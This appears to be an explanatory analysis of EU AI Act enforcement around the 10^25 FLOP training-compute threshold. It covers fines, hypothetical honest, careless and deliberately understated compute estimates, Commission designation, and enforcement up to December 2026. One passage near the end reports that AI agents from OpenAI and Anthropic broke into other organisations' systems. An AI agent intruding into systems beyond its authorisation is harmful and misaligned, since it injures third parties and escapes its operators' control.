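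The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is 30% of annual turnover for a company with turnover of €50 million. Small companies therefore face the highest maximum relative to their size, and they are also the most likely to have models near the threshold, though any fine must be proportionate.

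The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". It must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to act, and if the conduct is continuous, that period starts when the conduct ends. Each formal step restarts the five years, normally up to a maximum of ten years in total. A failure to notify arguably continues until the provider notifies, so the period would not start before then, even if the provider made its low estimate years earlier.

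The guidelines don't bind providers, so an inaccurate estimate is an infringement only if it leads a provider to fail to notify the Commission, keep incorrect technical documentation, or give the Commission incorrect information. Article 101 mentions incorrect information in the same clause as requests under Article 91, so it is unclear whether that clause covers a wrong figure in a notification the Commission didn't request.

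### Three estimates that turn out to be wrong

In the hypothetical cases below, all three providers estimate that their model's training compute is below the threshold and don't notify the Commission, but the true total is above it.

| | Honest estimate | Careless estimate | Chosen figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded estimate (FLOP) | 9.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| True total (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^25 |
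| Estimate too low by | 25% | 60% | 17% |
| True total above the estimate by | 33% | 150% | 21% |
| Within the 30% tolerance in hindsight | No | No | Yes |
| Probable finding under Article 101 | No fault | Negligence | Intention |

The first provider bought 1.9 trillion tokens of private synthetic data. The seller wouldn't disclose the size of the model that generated them, so the provider reasonably assumed 200 billion active parameters. A year later, it learned that the model had a trillion, which added 3 × 10^24 FLOP to its estimate of training compute.

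The estimate is just outside the 30% tolerance, because the Commission measures the tolerance from the reported figure. That shouldn't matter much, since paragraph 123 calls for the provider's best judgement, which can only rest on what it knows at the time. The provider now has to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission can require it to fulfil the duties it missed, but would struggle to justify a fine.

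Neither the Act nor the guidelines explains how to treat the year in between. The Commission considers that the extra duties apply from when the model meets the condition, even though this provider couldn't have known that it did. If the provider didn't report a serious incident during that year, it would technically have broken the rules, but presumably without the fault that a fine requires.

The second provider made a careless estimate. It multiplied its training tokens by a published number of operations per token without noticing that the source counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation, so it got 8 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10^25. It also forgot to count about 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate private synthetic data.

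The provider would have found the first mistake by quickly comparing its estimate with 6PD, and the second by checking the Commission's list of what to count. The estimate is therefore hard to describe as a best judgement. Article 101 doesn't define negligence, and no court appears to have applied it to a compute estimate, so it is unclear how much checking a provider must do. A written record of its checks would help the provider's defence.

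The error is a factor of 2.5, well below the factor of ten that Erben and colleagues treat as evidence of non-compliance. The AI Office would probably find the error only by asking to see the calculation.

**The chosen figure.** The third provider has a detailed count of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. Its managers ask for an estimate by another method, which gives 9.5 × 10^24, and record that figure instead. This is the most accurate of the three estimates, and the only one within 30% of the true value, but it is also the most serious case because the provider knew from its first count that the model met the threshold. Its two-week notification period had therefore already started. The tolerance would help the provider only on the generous reading, which allows any figure within the margin.

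The maximum fine under Article 101 is the same for intentional and negligent infringements, although the Commission must take the gravity of the infringement into account. Proof would be difficult because the recorded figure looks plausible, so the Commission would need to get the earlier count from a whistleblower or by requesting it from the provider. The provider could also be fined for withholding the count after a formal request.

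A provider might suspect that a detailed count would exceed 10^25 and deliberately avoid making one. The Act doesn't specify whether such a provider counts as knowing that the threshold will be met. The provider would still risk liability, because the duty to notify also arises when the model meets the threshold, and avoiding an obvious calculation looks at least negligent.

### Why a low estimate is not a full escape

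A model estimated to have used less than 10^25 floating-point operations in training is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but it still belongs in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues rely on this rule when they argue that the threshold doesn't have to fall as training becomes more efficient.

Two footnotes in the European Commission's guidelines limit the duty to notify to models that meet a compute threshold, at least until a delegated act adds other tests. The provider of an exceptionally capable model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore have the systemic-risk duties but apparently no duty to notify the Commission.

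The Commission can itself designate a model as having systemic risk under the criteria in Annex XIII. The provider's duties then start when the Commission informs it. The provider can ask for a reassessment from six months after the decision, but it must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since then.

A second kind of designation applies to providers that should have notified the Commission but didn't. Their duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so staying silent doesn't delay them, and the provider also risks a fine. The guidelines allow the six-month reassessment only for the first kind. They also tie the right to contest the classification to the provider's notification, so it is unclear whether a provider that never notified still has that right.

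The Commission can designate a model only if it counts as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues consider ESM3, for example, a potential aid to biological weapons development, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input. But ESM3 doesn't produce human language, which the guidelines rely on heavily to identify general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

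### Arguing that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk

When a provider notifies the Commission that a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, it can argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it has them but exceptionally poses no systemic risk. To support the first argument, it can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished.

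This case is hard to make early because, as Erben and colleagues point out, a provider that notifies the Commission before pre-training has no model to test. They suggest that the provider compare the planned architecture or functions with those of existing models.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. The provider can also see the Commission's file. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision, and the duties apply while the provider waits.

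Even after accepting a provider's argument, the Commission can reverse its decision if the information behind it was substantially incorrect, and it can designate the model later. Underestimating compute is therefore still a risk for a provider that has notified the Commission. If a provider declared 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and persuaded the Commission that its model was far behind the leading models, but the real figure was 2 × 10^25, the Commission could reconsider its decision, because it weighs how far a model exceeds the threshold.

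### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph reports that the campaign group Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts also advises the AI Office and the national authorities.

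The first formal requests went out at the end of August to more than 30 providers, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). One set of questions covered safety and security, and the other mainly covered copyright and transparency. Most recipients had not yet been in informal contact with the AI Office. They could well include providers with models near the threshold, but there is no public sign that the questions covered training compute.

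In October, the Commission confirmed that it had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission later asked for more details, including the number of incidents and the companies' changes to their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

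No public case appears to have depended on a compute figure so far. This is unsurprising, since the early disputes involve developers whose largest models are far above 10^25 FLOP. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute. They argued that the most demanding duties currently depend on what providers declare about themselves.

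Outsiders can't easily tell which providers have notified the Commission. Article 52(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep the list up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no official list appears to be public. Without one, a company that builds on a model near the threshold has to ask the provider whether the model is classified as having systemic risk.
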